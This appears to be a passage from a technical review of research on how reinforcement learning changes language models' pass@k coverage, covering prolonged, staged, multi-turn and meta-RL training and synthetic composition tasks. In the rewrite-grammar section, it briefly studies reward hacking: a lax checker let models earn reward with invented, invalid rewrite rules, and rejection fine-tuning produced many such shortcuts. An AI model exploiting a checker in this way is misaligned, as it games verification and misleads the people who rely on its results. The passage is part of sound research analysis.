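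## Repeated-sampling tests after longer, staged and multi-turn training

The coverage losses in the previous section came mostly from training on a fixed set of problems, each answered in a single response. Longer training does not reliably prevent these losses. Helping the model with problems at the edge of its ability and letting it act over many turns with feedback from its environment both look more promising.

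### Longer training

The main claim that longer training expands what a model can solve comes from ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), which Liu, Diao and colleagues introduced in 2025. Wu and colleagues gave a ProRL model and its base model up to 1,024 attempts per question. The ProRL model had higher coverage than the base model on arc_1d (one-dimensional pattern puzzles), boxnet (planning how to move boxes) and graph_color_vertex20 (colouring a graph with 20 vertices). It had lower coverage on leg_counting (adding up the legs of a list of animals), family_relationships and power_function.

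On leg_counting, ProRL answered 28% of questions correctly in one attempt, against 4% for the base model. With 1,024 attempts, the base model reached 40% and ProRL only 30%. The extra attempts added only two points to ProRL's score, and on the questions it could solve at all, it succeeded about 93% of the time (28/30), so its answers had become almost fixed, whether right or wrong. Some of the base model's 40% could be luck, since a plausible whole number is much easier to guess than a valid graph colouring.

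Wu and colleagues also made six comparisons between base and trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. The trained models could still solve roughly 93% to 99% of the questions that their base models could solve, but they lost more questions than they gained, even at 14 billion weights. The three tasks where ProRL's coverage grew make it hard to maintain that outcome rewards can never widen coverage, but they don't show that longer training caused the growth.

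The problems a model learns from may matter more than the number of updates. Yuan and colleagues trained separate models that each learned only from prompts with zero, one, four or eight successes in eight attempts. Learning only from prompts with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks tested, while learning from prompts with more successes could lower it, with larger drops as the number of successes rose. This suggests that a long run spent mostly on problems the model can already solve would narrow coverage further.

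*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that the boundary can both shrink and expand during training, and recommends prolonged training that updates only on below-average answers. The paper's reason is that successful answers can contain mistakes. If a model writes faulty code, then notices and repairs the fault, ordinary GRPO reinforces the whole answer, including the faulty code. The proposed variant does not reinforce any of it. The paper reports that the variant achieves competitive scores and preserves most of the base model's diversity. However, a model trained with it still learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, because no answer is below the group's average.

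The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. In one experiment in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the same model was first fine-tuned on written solutions, pass@32 rose considerably, then fell slightly during reinforcement learning. A model that has already seen good solutions may have less to find through its own attempts. But failing 32 attempts is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a pass rate of nearly 9% on that problem would still fail all 32 about 5% of the time.

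### Training in stages

A more direct approach is to keep moving the training problems to where the model sometimes succeeds. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Cai, Fang and colleagues, starts from the chance that a group of G attempts contains both a success and a failure, which GRPO needs in order to learn anything from the reward:

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

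With groups of eight, that chance is 0.8% at a pass rate of 0.1%, 34% at 5% and 99% at 50%. When p is small, the chance is approximately G × p, so doubling the pass rate nearly doubles the number of useful groups.

Their method repeats three steps. The researchers first give the model up to 256 attempts at each training problem, three times over, and sort the problems by how many attempts the first success takes: one, 2 to 8, 9 to 32, 33 to 256, or more than 256. Next they take 20 to 43 problems from the two hardest categories, prompt a stronger model to write solutions, check its work midway and consider a second method, and fine-tune the original model on those solutions. They then run GRPO on problems of varied difficulty, including the hard ones and enough that the model can sometimes solve. After that they measure difficulty again, because the training has changed which problems are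 hard.

Cai and colleagues ran three such rounds on five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using mathematics problems from the DAPO training set. The table gives pass@256, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 (all scores in %):

| Starting model | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | Three staged rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
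| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |

Staged training raised the average by 9.8 points, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. The averages give each AIME set the same weight as MATH500, which has 500 problems. An AIME set has 30, so a 10-point gain on one means three more problems solved.

The change is still large when counted by problem. The five starting models failed 538 problems in total, and the trained models solved 226 of these. The trained models also failed 38 problems that their starting models had solved. The paper's count of 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct looks wrong, because its benchmark scores imply 53. The other four models gained 173 problems and lost 33.

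However, the training used a teacher's solutions as well as rewards. A few dozen of these solutions may be enough to raise a pass rate from nearly zero to a level from which GRPO can improve it. The paper compares the complete method only with the starting models and ordinary GRPO. It doesn't test the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, or the staging without the teacher, so its results don't show which part widened coverage.

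Some of the gain may also have little to do with mathematics. The DeepSeek model in the table had already learned from R1's reasoning, yet it starts at 15.2% on MATH500 in one attempt, compared with 49.8% for the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A limit on answer length that cut off its reasoning would explain the low score, but the paper doesn't state the limit. If the limit did cut off its reasoning, training the model to finish sooner would raise pass@256 without teaching it a new procedure.

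The first round for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct suggests the same thing. It consisted of 25 teacher solutions followed by GRPO on the 113 training problems that the model had failed. The number of training problems the model solved at the first attempt in all three measurements then rose from 141 to 1,070, out of 1,948. Such a small amount of training probably didn't teach the model separate methods for more than 900 other problems. A general change in how it wrote or finished its answers seems more likely.

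The single-attempt scores are also unreliable. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 after staged training, the main results list a pass@1 of 63.9%, but the full pass@k curve shows 46.1% for one attempt and 63.9% for two. The pass@256 figures don't have this inconsistency. They are decent evidence that a little teaching combined with reinforcement learning can widen coverage, but they don't show whether staging by difficulty could do so with rewards alone.

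### Agents that act over many turns

An agent can act on what it has just found out within an episode, and repeated sampling can't replace this. For example, to name the nationality of a film's director, the agent must first look up the director and then search for that person. If it may search only once per attempt, it can't use the director's name in a second search, however many attempts it gets. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, by Zhai and colleagues, therefore measures pass@(k, T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may use at most T rounds of interaction.

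Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps on 200 search questions. The base and trained models were then tested with up to 64 attempts and five rounds of searching. On 100 questions that needed two dependent searches, the base model's single-attempt success rate was 36.3%, compared with 33.5% for the trained model. But over repeated attempts, the trained model solved 81 questions at least once and the base model solved 77. The trained model solved five questions that the base model never solved, and failed on one that the base model did solve.

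Those counts are too small to be strong evidence. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. On 100 mathematics problems not used in training, each model solved three that the other missed, which gives an idea of how much such counts vary by chance. The comparison with supervised training is stronger evidence. A model fine-tuned on expert searches for the same 200 questions missed nine of the two-search questions that the reward-trained model solved, and solved only one that the reward-trained model missed.

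Larger and more consistent differences appear in Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and tested four main tasks:

- FrozenLake, a grid on which the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole, with up to 70 turns
- DeepCoder-MT, programming problems on which the agent can revise its code after seeing test results, with up to 10 turns
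- BFCL, a test of calling software tools, with up to 24 turns
- InterCode-SQL, database queries that the agent can run and correct, with up to 10 turns

The experiments used GRPO, GiGPO and PPO. GiGPO extends GRPO by also comparing actions taken from the same state in different episodes, while PPO trains a second network to predict how well an episode will go from each point. In a single series of comparisons, models trained with each algorithm had higher success rates than their base models at every number of attempts, up to 128. The same was true of GRPO on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and with models from two other families.

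The lead depends on how many turns the agent may take. For Qwen3-4B, these are the scores with eight attempts, first with a quarter of the usual turns and then with all of them (all scores in %):

| Training | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT | BFCL | InterCode-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 / 61.6 | 34.0 / 48.3 | 3.0 / 26.4 | 23.1 / 33.5 |
| GRPO | 28.7 / 72.4 | 29.2 / 59.0 | 2.5 / 30.2 | 23.1 / 46.0 |
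| GiGPO | 38.4 / 76.5 | 28.8 / 58.8 | 3.4 / 31.3 | 23.4 / 45.0 |
| PPO | 38.5 / 80.0 | 29.5 / 55.0 | 4.2 / 33.4 | 22.4 / 41.0 |

The trained models outperform the base model on every benchmark when they are allowed all their turns. With a quarter of the turns, GRPO loses its advantage, and all three trained models do worse than the base model on DeepCoder-MT. Having too few turns can make some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks impossible for any agent, but every programming problem can in principle be solved on the first submission.

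### How small gains compound

One reason interaction might change the outcome is that errors multiply. If a task takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the task in 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, of its attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds in 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The effect on repeated sampling depends heavily on the length of the task:

| Steps | 80% per step: one attempt / 128 attempts | 95% per step: one attempt / 128 attempts |
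|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% / 100% | 77% / 100% |
| 20 | 1.2% / 77% | 36% / 100% |
| 40 | 0.013% / 1.7% | 13% / 100% |

With five steps, the two agents succeed equally often when each gets 128 attempts. With 40 steps, the weaker agent almost never succeeds and the stronger one almost always does, although the improvement in each step is the same.

Measurements by Zhu and colleagues don't fit the version of this explanation in which training makes every step a little better. They put the base model and the GRPO-trained model in identical situations, sampled 16 next actions from each, and scored the actions by calculating the exact value of every move in FrozenLake and running the unit tests in DeepCoder-MT. The trained model's actions were better in only 42.8% of FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of programming situations. On DeepCoder-MT, the average quality of a step fell during training while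 the success rate of whole episodes rose.

The trained model handled errors better than the base model. The researchers introduced errors by making a bad move in FrozenLake or having a smaller model damage the code. The trained model then chose the better action in about two-thirds of cases. Continuing from the same errors, it completed 51.3% of FrozenLake tasks, against 38.6% for the base model, and 38.5% of programming tasks, against 22.9%. On BFCL, it corrected a failed tool call with its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the base model.

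Learning to recover from errors can compound in the same way. Suppose an agent still gets each of 20 steps right on the first try 80% of the time, but learns to repair three-quarters of its errors. Each step then ends correctly with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.95, and success on the whole task rises from 1.2% to 36%. But each repair uses at least one extra turn, so an agent that makes four errors in 20 steps, the average at this rate, needs at least 24 turns. An agent limited to 20 turns can succeed only by making no errors, so its success rate is again 1.2%. The gains from GRPO in the table of results likewise vanish when turns are scarce.

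Changing the training setup can reduce the dependence on turns. Zhu and colleagues varied the permitted number of turns during training and told the model how many remained. With a quarter of the turns, the GRPO-trained 4-billion-weight model scored 38.1% on DeepCoder-MT, compared with 29.2% after ordinary training and 34.0% before either. Ordinary training apparently did little to encourage a correct first submission, since the model could usually repair a poor one.

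The base model already repaired over a quarter of the failed tool calls, so checking a result and correcting it was common before this training. Doing so more often is therefore sharpening rather than a new algorithm. On a long enough task, the complete run could still qualify as a new algorithm, as in the earlier example of a solution with 50 decisions.

Testing the base model on a shorter version of the task would help show whether training taught it a new method or made it more reliable at one it already had. If the base model can cross a small FrozenLake map by the same method that the trained model uses on a large one, it already has the method and lacks only the reliability to sustain it. If it wanders at random on small maps too, training probably supplied the method. The pass@k curves can't distinguish these cases. In FrozenLake, the base model solved 61.6% of the maps within eight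 attempts, which makes reliability the more likely explanation there.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the base and trained models gave to actions on Terminal-Bench. Each of the trained model's actions was about as likely under the base model as the base model's own actions, but the trained model gave its complete successful episodes a probability e²²⁸ times higher than the base model did. They take this as a sign that training improves how familiar actions fit together over a long episode. But the ratio depends on the exact wording, so many slight changes of style could also produce it, which makes it poor evidence of a new plan.

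Zhai and colleagues reach a similar view of their search agent. Both the base and the trained model stopped benefiting after two rounds of searching, so training hadn't taught longer chains of searches. They conclude that training shifted probability towards the base model's more successful strategies, but they also call the result an expansion of capability. The two descriptions are compatible only because the expansion is relative to 64 attempts, and a strategy that succeeds 1% of the time on a given question has about a 53% chance of failing in all 64.

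### Training agents to learn from earlier attempts

Correcting a mistake within an episode is a simple form of adaptation. A stronger test is whether a model can fail at a task, work out why, and do better on its next attempt without changing its weights. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, used a method called LaMer to train Qwen3-4B to do this. LaMer is a form of meta-reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to train a procedure that itself learns, as in the earlier RL² experiments with slot-machine levers.

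In ordinary training, the attempts at a task are independent. LaMer links three of them in a series. After a failure, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan, and begins the same task again with the reflection and the record of the failed attempt in its context. The credit for attempt n includes the later rewards:

Gₙ = gₙ + γ · gₙ₊₁ + γ² · gₙ₊₂ + …

Here gₙ is the reward from attempt n alone, and γ is usually 0.6. A success earns 10, so a failed first attempt gets a credit of 6 if the second succeeds, or 3.6 if success comes on the third (ignoring a further discount for steps within each attempt). This can make it worthwhile to use an early attempt to gather information. Training also rewards the reflection according to how the next attempt turns out.

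The researchers compared LaMer with GiGPO training on the same number of attempts: eight series of three for LaMer and 24 separate attempts for GiGPO. The tasks were Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets), Minesweeper and Webshop (finding and buying a specified product). The table gives the share of tasks solved after one attempt and within three (all scores in %):

| Agent | Sokoban | Minesweeper | Webshop |
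|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain retries | 6.8 / 12.9 | 4.5 / 8.6 | 1.4 / 2.3 |
| Base model with reflections | 6.4 / 12.1 | 5.5 / 9.8 | 2.7 / 3.5 |
| GiGPO, plain retries | 41.6 / 44.1 | 52.0 / 55.1 | 73.4 / 75.2 |
| GiGPO with LaMer's memory, within three | 47.9 | 60.4 | 74.0 |
| LaMer | 42.4 / 55.9 | 44.1 / 74.4 | 67.8 / 89.1 |

The base model hardly adapts from one attempt to the next. Compared with plain retries, reflections didn't improve its results on Sokoban and added only about one point on the other two tasks. The LaMer-trained agent did worse than the GiGPO agent on its first attempt at Minesweeper and Webshop, but far better within three attempts. In Minesweeper, it later solved 54% of the boards it had failed the first time, while the GiGPO agent with plain retries solved about 6% of the boards it had failed.

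The most useful comparison is with a GiGPO agent given the same memory, because it separates having the information from being able to use it. The memory raised the agent's score by 3.8 points on Sokoban and 5.3 on Minesweeper, but lowered it slightly on Webshop. LaMer was still ahead by 8 to 15 points. Linking the attempts during training seems to have taught the model to use its failures. This training took twice as long because the model must generate the three attempts one after another.

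Some of the improvement may come from the variety of the attempts. Jiang and colleagues found that LaMer's agents varied their actions more than the GiGPO agents did, and varied attempts are more likely to include a success even if the agent learns nothing between them. To rule this out, the researchers would need to test the trained agent without its memory, or with a record from another task in its place. The closest they came was to train separate versions with different memories. On Sokoban, the version that saw only the records of its attempts solved 34.8% of puzzles within three attempts, and the version that saw only its reflections solved 56.4%. This suggests that reflections matter to training, but it doesn't show how an agent trained with reflections would perform without them.

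The reflections are not always sound either. In a Minesweeper example from the paper, the agent recommends opening a cell because it is not next to any opened cell, then supports the choice by citing the number on an opened neighbour. The agent might improve through a cruder rule, such as avoiding the cell that ended the last attempt. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the starting model, LaMer's score on Sokoban rose only from 17.6% to 20.3% over three attempts, so it already had most of its lead over GiGPO on the first attempt.

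The learned behaviour does carry over to some tasks outside the training set. LaMer kept its lead on Sokoban puzzles with more boxes and Minesweeper boards with more mines. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the researchers trained agents to fetch, examine, clean and heat objects, then tested them on two kinds of chore they had not practised:

| Agent | Cool an object and put it away | Put away two objects |
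|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.8% | 21.2% |
| Ordinary reward training | 58.1% | 36.0% |
| LaMer | 81.0% | 50.2% |

Both closely resemble the training tasks. Cooling an object takes much the same steps as heating one, with a different appliance. The base model also managed both fairly often, so the scores are better evidence that a trained skill transfers to similar chores than that the base model lacked the skill before training.

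Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, looked for transfer between less similar tasks. Their method, PAPRIKA, uses ten groups of tasks in which the agent must gather information to succeed, including twenty questions, Wordle, Battleship, a murder mystery and choosing the best of several slot-machine levers. The agent adapts within one episode, reading each reply and deciding what to ask or try next. They report that training on some of the groups improved performance on groups the model had never practised, with no further updates to its weights. If the model improved by making better use of the replies, that is broader evidence of a learned way of adapting than success on a new household chore.

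PAPRIKA samples many varied episodes from the starting model, pairs the best episode on each task with a worse one, and trains the model to prefer the better of the two. Unlike the reward training discussed so far, it doesn't collect new attempts as the model improves. Tajwar and colleagues expect that doing so would work better but use more compute. The starting model had therefore already produced every episode it was trained to prefer. On the practised tasks, this is sharpening, since the starting model occasionally gathered information well and training made it do so usually. The transfer to other groups of tasks suggests that training strengthened, at least in part, a general habit, such as asking questions that rule out many possibilities, rather than a set of moves for each game.

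## Experiments in which the starting abilities are known

With an ordinary language model, it is hard to tell whether a procedure is absent or just rare. Outsiders can't inspect the pretraining data, and a procedure can take so many forms that even the developers would struggle to search trillions of tokens for it. To avoid this problem, researchers can pretrain a small model on text generated by a program, so that they know every procedure the text demonstrates. They can also take an existing model, invent a task, such as applying functions with meaningless names, and teach the model the parts of the task before reward training begins.

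Both approaches still need repeated sampling, because a network can produce a procedure that never appeared in its training text. An invented task also ensures only that the individual functions are new to the model. A model that has read millions of computer programs has already seen other functions nested inside one another.

### The rewrite grammar

Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a 12-layer Transformer on strings of letters. Their grammar has 20 letters, each of which can expand into one to three fixed strings of two to six letters. A contraction reverses an expansion. To make the pretraining text, a program started with a random word and applied one valid rule at a time, chosen at random. For each step, it wrote a line with the word before, the rule and the word after. The steps didn't lead towards any goal.

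Reward training added a goal. A program chose a letter, expanded it several times, and showed the model only the resulting word and the original letter. The model had to shrink the word back to that letter. One example in the paper's appendix takes four contractions:

bbimrgdg → bbqgdg → bbqjg → sqjg → b

Each line of a solution contains the whole word before and after the step, so solutions soon become long, and the researchers limited the model's output to 256 tokens. A solution that applies one rule per line fits within this limit only at the easiest of five levels. At the other levels, the model must do more than one step per line.

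There are two valid ways to do that. A macro contraction combines steps that depend on each other. If ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, the ordinary solution rewrites bae as bc and then as a, while a macro goes from bae to a in one line. A parallel contraction combines steps that affect different letters. In the longer example, imr contracts to q and gd contracts to j, so one line can go from bbimrgdg to bbqjg. A macro can then go from bbqjg to b, which cuts the solution from four lines to two. The pretraining text contains no examples of either kind.

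The reward was 1 if the solution ended in the target letter and each line began with the word the previous line produced, and 0 otherwise. The checker didn't test whether the lines obeyed the grammar, so a model could earn the full reward by inventing a rule that turned the whole word into the target. The experiment therefore also tested whether training leads to valid combinations or to cheating.

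With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the pretrained model solved 14 of the 80 test problems (17.5%) and none of the 32 at the two hardest levels. It failed all of its more than 32,000 attempts at those 32 problems, so its average pass rate on the two levels was below about 0.01%, at 95% confidence. After training with GRPO, the model solved problems from both levels within 16 attempts.

Training first made the model better at single contractions. Combined rules, or macros, then became more common, and they outnumbered single contractions from around iteration 12,500 (an iteration is one round of sampling and updating). Since GRPO can strengthen only what a model has already written, the first macros must have appeared by chance. A problem one step too long for the limit needs just one macro, so macros could earn rewards there well before the model could solve problems that needed several.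 The pretrained model therefore probably wrote single macros rarely and effectively never wrote complete solutions to the hardest problems.

The researchers sampled four attempts per prompt. With P prompts per iteration, the model had made 4 × P × 12,500 = 50,000 × P attempts by iteration 12,500, so the rewards carried at most 50,000 × P bits. The paper doesn't give P. The limit would be 3.2 million bits with 64 prompts per iteration, and 50,000 even with one.

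That is far more than the macros require. The 38 rules of the grammar in the appendix combine into about 200 two-step macros. Selecting one takes fewer than 8 bits, and marking each one as useful or useless takes about 200 bits in total. Training provided less information than the maximum because the model rarely solved the hard problems early on, but the slow part of learning was probably coming across the macros at all.

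### Why failures helped

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained the model by rejection fine-tuning, with the same prompts and number of attempts. Rejection fine-tuning did well early on but then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving.

The early success makes sense mathematically. If J is the success rate and the reward is 0 or 1, then:

∇J = P(success) · E[∇ log p(transcript) | success]

Rejection fine-tuning updates the weights in the direction of the average on the right. With unlimited samples, this would be the same direction as a policy gradient update.

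With four samples per prompt, coincidences matter much more. Suppose two attempts succeed and two fail, and the same invalid rewrite appears in one success and both failures. Rejection fine-tuning copies the successful attempts, including the invalid rewrite. GRPO compares successes with failures, so it makes the rewrite less likely because it is more common in the failures. In the experiment, rejection fine-tuning produced many invalid shortcuts, while GRPO increasingly produced valid ones. Both methods had the same scores, so GRPO's advantage came from using the failures to tell useful steps from accidental ones.

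This comparison would not prevent every form of cheating. If the model had often used an invented rule to jump to the target, that rule would have appeared mainly in successful attempts, and GRPO would have reinforced it. So the outcome depended partly on which mistakes the pretrained model tended to make.

### What pretraining had to contain

To find out what the model needed beforehand, the researchers changed how often contractions appeared in the pretraining text by multiplying the weight of every available contraction by a factor ρ. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, the chance of a contraction is 1/4 with ρ = 1 and 4/7 with the usual setting, ρ = 4. Higher values also produce longer runs of contractions, because the program tends to keep shrinking a word once it can.

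Models pretrained with low ρ never reliably learned the combined rules, and higher ρ made these rules appear earlier and more often. The researchers then made a text with about as many contractions as the ρ = 2 text but fewer in a row. A model pretrained on it behaved much like one pretrained with ρ = 1. To learn the combinations, the model evidently needed practice at following one contraction with another as well as knowledge of the individual rules.

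The result meets the standard for recombination set out at the start, because the pretrained model can carry out each step but doesn't produce the whole solution in 1,024 attempts. However, it failed to find a short solution, and with a longer token limit it might have solved many of the same problems one rule at a time. A macro in this grammar is also a fixed string, so the trained model may simply have memorised a few hundred useful replacements.

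### Boolean circuits

Abdulsalam and colleagues addressed the memorisation problem in an experiment that trained Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits, which combine true-or-false inputs through gates such as AND and OR. They replaced the gate names with meaningless tokens, then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model what each gate did and how to eliminate one gate at a time. None of the examples showed the combined simplifications that the researchers later studied.

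The limit here was 128 tokens. The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solutions fit within it, but rarely solved circuits that needed longer ones, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solutions were one line too long, 20 with solutions two lines too long, six with solutions three lines too long and four with solutions four lines too long. All of its successful answers on these circuits used at least one valid macro, and a program confirmed that every step was correct.

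Variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising strings. In the table, ⊕ is true when exactly one input is true, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

| Simplification | Needed during reward training | Correct uses on test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | yes | 20 of 20 |
| X ∧ (Y ⊕ ¬Y) → X | yes | 22 of 22 |
| X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | no | 7 of 9 |
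| (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X | no | 0 of 11 |

The first three simplifications each remove a part that is always true or always false. The model generalized this to a case it had never needed in training, but it never used the last simplification, absorption, which works differently.

The circuits give better evidence than the grammar that the model learned a reusable procedure, but they leave more doubt about whether it lacked that procedure at the start. Qwen3-4B's training data almost certainly included Boolean algebra. The meaningless tokens make that knowledge harder to use, but a model that has learned how a gate behaves may still identify it as a familiar Boolean gate.

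### Composing known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested composition more directly. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings, for example by reordering or filtering characters, and gave them names such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first solved single-function problems with the definitions in the prompt. The researchers then removed the definitions and fine-tuned the model on its correct solutions, so it had to remember what each function did.

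In the second stage, the model practised on some of the functions and took its tests on others, without ever seeing the definitions again. The table gives its accuracy on new problems that apply two or three functions in a row:

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
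| Rewards on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Accuracy on four nested functions also rose, from 1% to 15%, although the model had practised only on pairs. The test functions never appeared in the practice pairs, so the model must have learned something general about applying one function to the result of another. It ignored or misread the nesting much less often, and 55% of the remaining failures were mistakes in applying a single function.

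The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reward training on string functions alone, a model that already had the basic Countdown skills solved 35% of the three-step puzzles. It hadn't trained on any Countdown problem that required composition.

Abdulsalam and colleagues object that an ordinary pretrained model may already have known how to compose functions, in which case training only made it do so more often. The table partly supports this, since the model trained on single functions could already solve some pairs. Yuan and colleagues answer that reward training also substantially raised pass@k on difficult compositions where the starting model's pass@k was near zero. This is good evidence that coverage grew, but it can't show where the general idea of composing functions came from.

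*Select and Improve* (2026) finds that reward training can't always supply that idea. Its problems chain together calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. When supervised fine-tuning included two-part examples, reward training greatly improved results on problems with three to five parts. When the model had learned the separate calculations but had seen no examples that combined them, reward training didn't improve results. The paper describes this finding as in tension with the string-function results.

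The results may differ because the models succeeded at different rates at the start. Yuan and colleagues gave rewards for two-part problems, some of which their model could already solve. *Select and Improve* gave rewards only for longer chains, where a model that had never practised composition might produce no successes for GRPO to strengthen. A test that began by training on two-part problems with rewards alone would help to settle this.

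Composition can also help with ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined problems so that a model needed the answer to the first problem to solve the second. After training on pairs, a 4-billion-weight model had 69.4% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40.3% after training on separate problems. A 30-billion-weight model gained about 20 points. These figures are averages over eight attempts, so the gains could be sharpening. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* reports that training on composed tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills may not be enough for the composed tasks.

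How hard a composition is to learn depends on its structure as well as its length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) represents Countdown solutions as trees. An expression such as (a + b) × (c − d) gives a balanced tree, while a − (b × (c + d)) gives a right-heavy one, with nearly all of the calculation on the right. Reward training enabled models to solve problems with more numbers and with tree shapes that had not appeared in training. The models learned shallow, balanced trees first and kept struggling with right-heavy ones.

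### Puzzles that the model never solved

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) looked for tasks with no initial successes. Its benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game about factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured squares. The model writes a program using two main kinds of instruction. "Pullers" remove a colour from the front of the tape and determine where the robot goes next, and "painters" add a colour to the end. Sun and colleagues invented the programming language and the puzzles, so neither could have been in the pretraining data.

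The experiments focused on a family of puzzles called HAS, in which the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. One natural solution uses a separate part of the program to record how much of the pattern has appeared so far. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, and training it using GRPO with a success-or-failure reward produced no improvement.

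Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of test cases that its program passed. The model improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than 1 in 10,000 programs passing every test. But when they switched back to the success-or-failure reward from this point, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose quickly to nearly 100%. They call this "grokking", a term for sudden generalization after a long period without visible progress.

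Each step included 16 attempts at each of 48 prompts, or 768 attempts. At a pass rate of 1 in 10,000, one attempt would succeed about every 13 steps. The 450 slow steps contained 345,600 attempts, and at a pass rate of no more than 1%, their scores carried at most about 28,000 bits, or 3.5 kilobytes. The model may also have been improving throughout this period. When successes are rare, each one makes the next more likely, and on a linear scale the pass rate looks flat until it becomes large.

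Replaying earlier successes made the jump happen earlier but slowed the later improvement. Adding feedback about failed tests to the model's context also made it happen earlier, but made training less stable. A curriculum that included pattern-matching puzzles prepared the model for HAS without partial credit, but one that used equally difficult puzzles about reading colours as binary numbers didn't. On a harder family called PREPEND, the model didn't find a complete solution even with partial credit.

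This is one of the clearest cases of rewards taking a pretrained language model from no observed successes to near-perfect performance on new problems. It is less clear what the model lacked at the start. Tracking a partly matched pattern is a standard technique in computer science, and Qwen3 may have known it but been unable to express it in the unfamiliar language. Sun and colleagues argue that the puzzles need distinctive strategies because the instructions are so limited. Asking the starting model to solve the same puzzles in Python, or to explain a solution in words, would help show whether the algorithm was unfamiliar or only the notation.

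A second set of tasks tested how far a learned skill extends. The model wrote programs to simulate balls bouncing inside containers. It trained on six kinds of problem, each with one complication, such as gravity or a rotating container. Accuracy on these problems jumped to about 70% near step 200. On harder versions, accuracy was 50–75% at the next level of difficulty and fell to single digits at the highest. The model had not trained on any combinations of complications, but after training it solved 60–70% of problems that combined two, up from almost none before.

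This contrasts with the string functions, where practice on single functions led to almost no improvement on compositions. Sun and colleagues suggest that a programmer can combine simulations by joining two pieces of code, while composition in mathematics often requires a new line of reasoning.

### Problems at the edge of a model's ability

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled pretraining as well as the task. They pretrained models with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of synthetic arithmetic word problems that each took two to ten operations. They then trained the models with GRPO on 200,000 samples from different ranges of difficulty. In the tests, a solution counted as correct only if both its steps and its answer were right.

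On problems within the pretraining range, reward training raised pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42%, but only when the training problems were slightly beyond the pretraining range, not when they were too easy or too hard. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved results even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the pretrained model almost never solved.

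Zhang and colleagues argue that this explains why studies of reward training disagree. Coverage has little room to grow on standard mathematics and code benchmarks, which resemble the pretraining data, but more on unfamiliar puzzles such as those used to test ProRL.

Greater reliability could explain part of the result. As in the earlier examples of multi-step tasks, a small improvement in each operation could greatly raise pass@128 on long problems while barely changing it on short ones. If that were the whole explanation, though, practice on easier problems should have helped with long ones too. Since it mattered which problems the model practised on, training probably also taught something specific to longer solutions, such as keeping track of more quantities.

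A second experiment changed the setting of the problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school, but kept the arithmetic the same. Reward training transferred the model's skills to the new setting only if pretraining had included enough simple two-operation examples from it. Transfer failed when these examples made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining mixture. When they made up 1%, the model could learn problems with up to 20 operations. If the percentage refers to tokens, 1% is about 100 million tokens, so the model needed far more than a few examples.

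Adding mid-training on problems similar to those used in reinforcement learning also helped. For the same total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. Next-token training can raise the pass rate enough for reinforcement learning to improve the model further, which fits the explanation suggested earlier for Cursor's continued pretraining.

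### A reward for coming close

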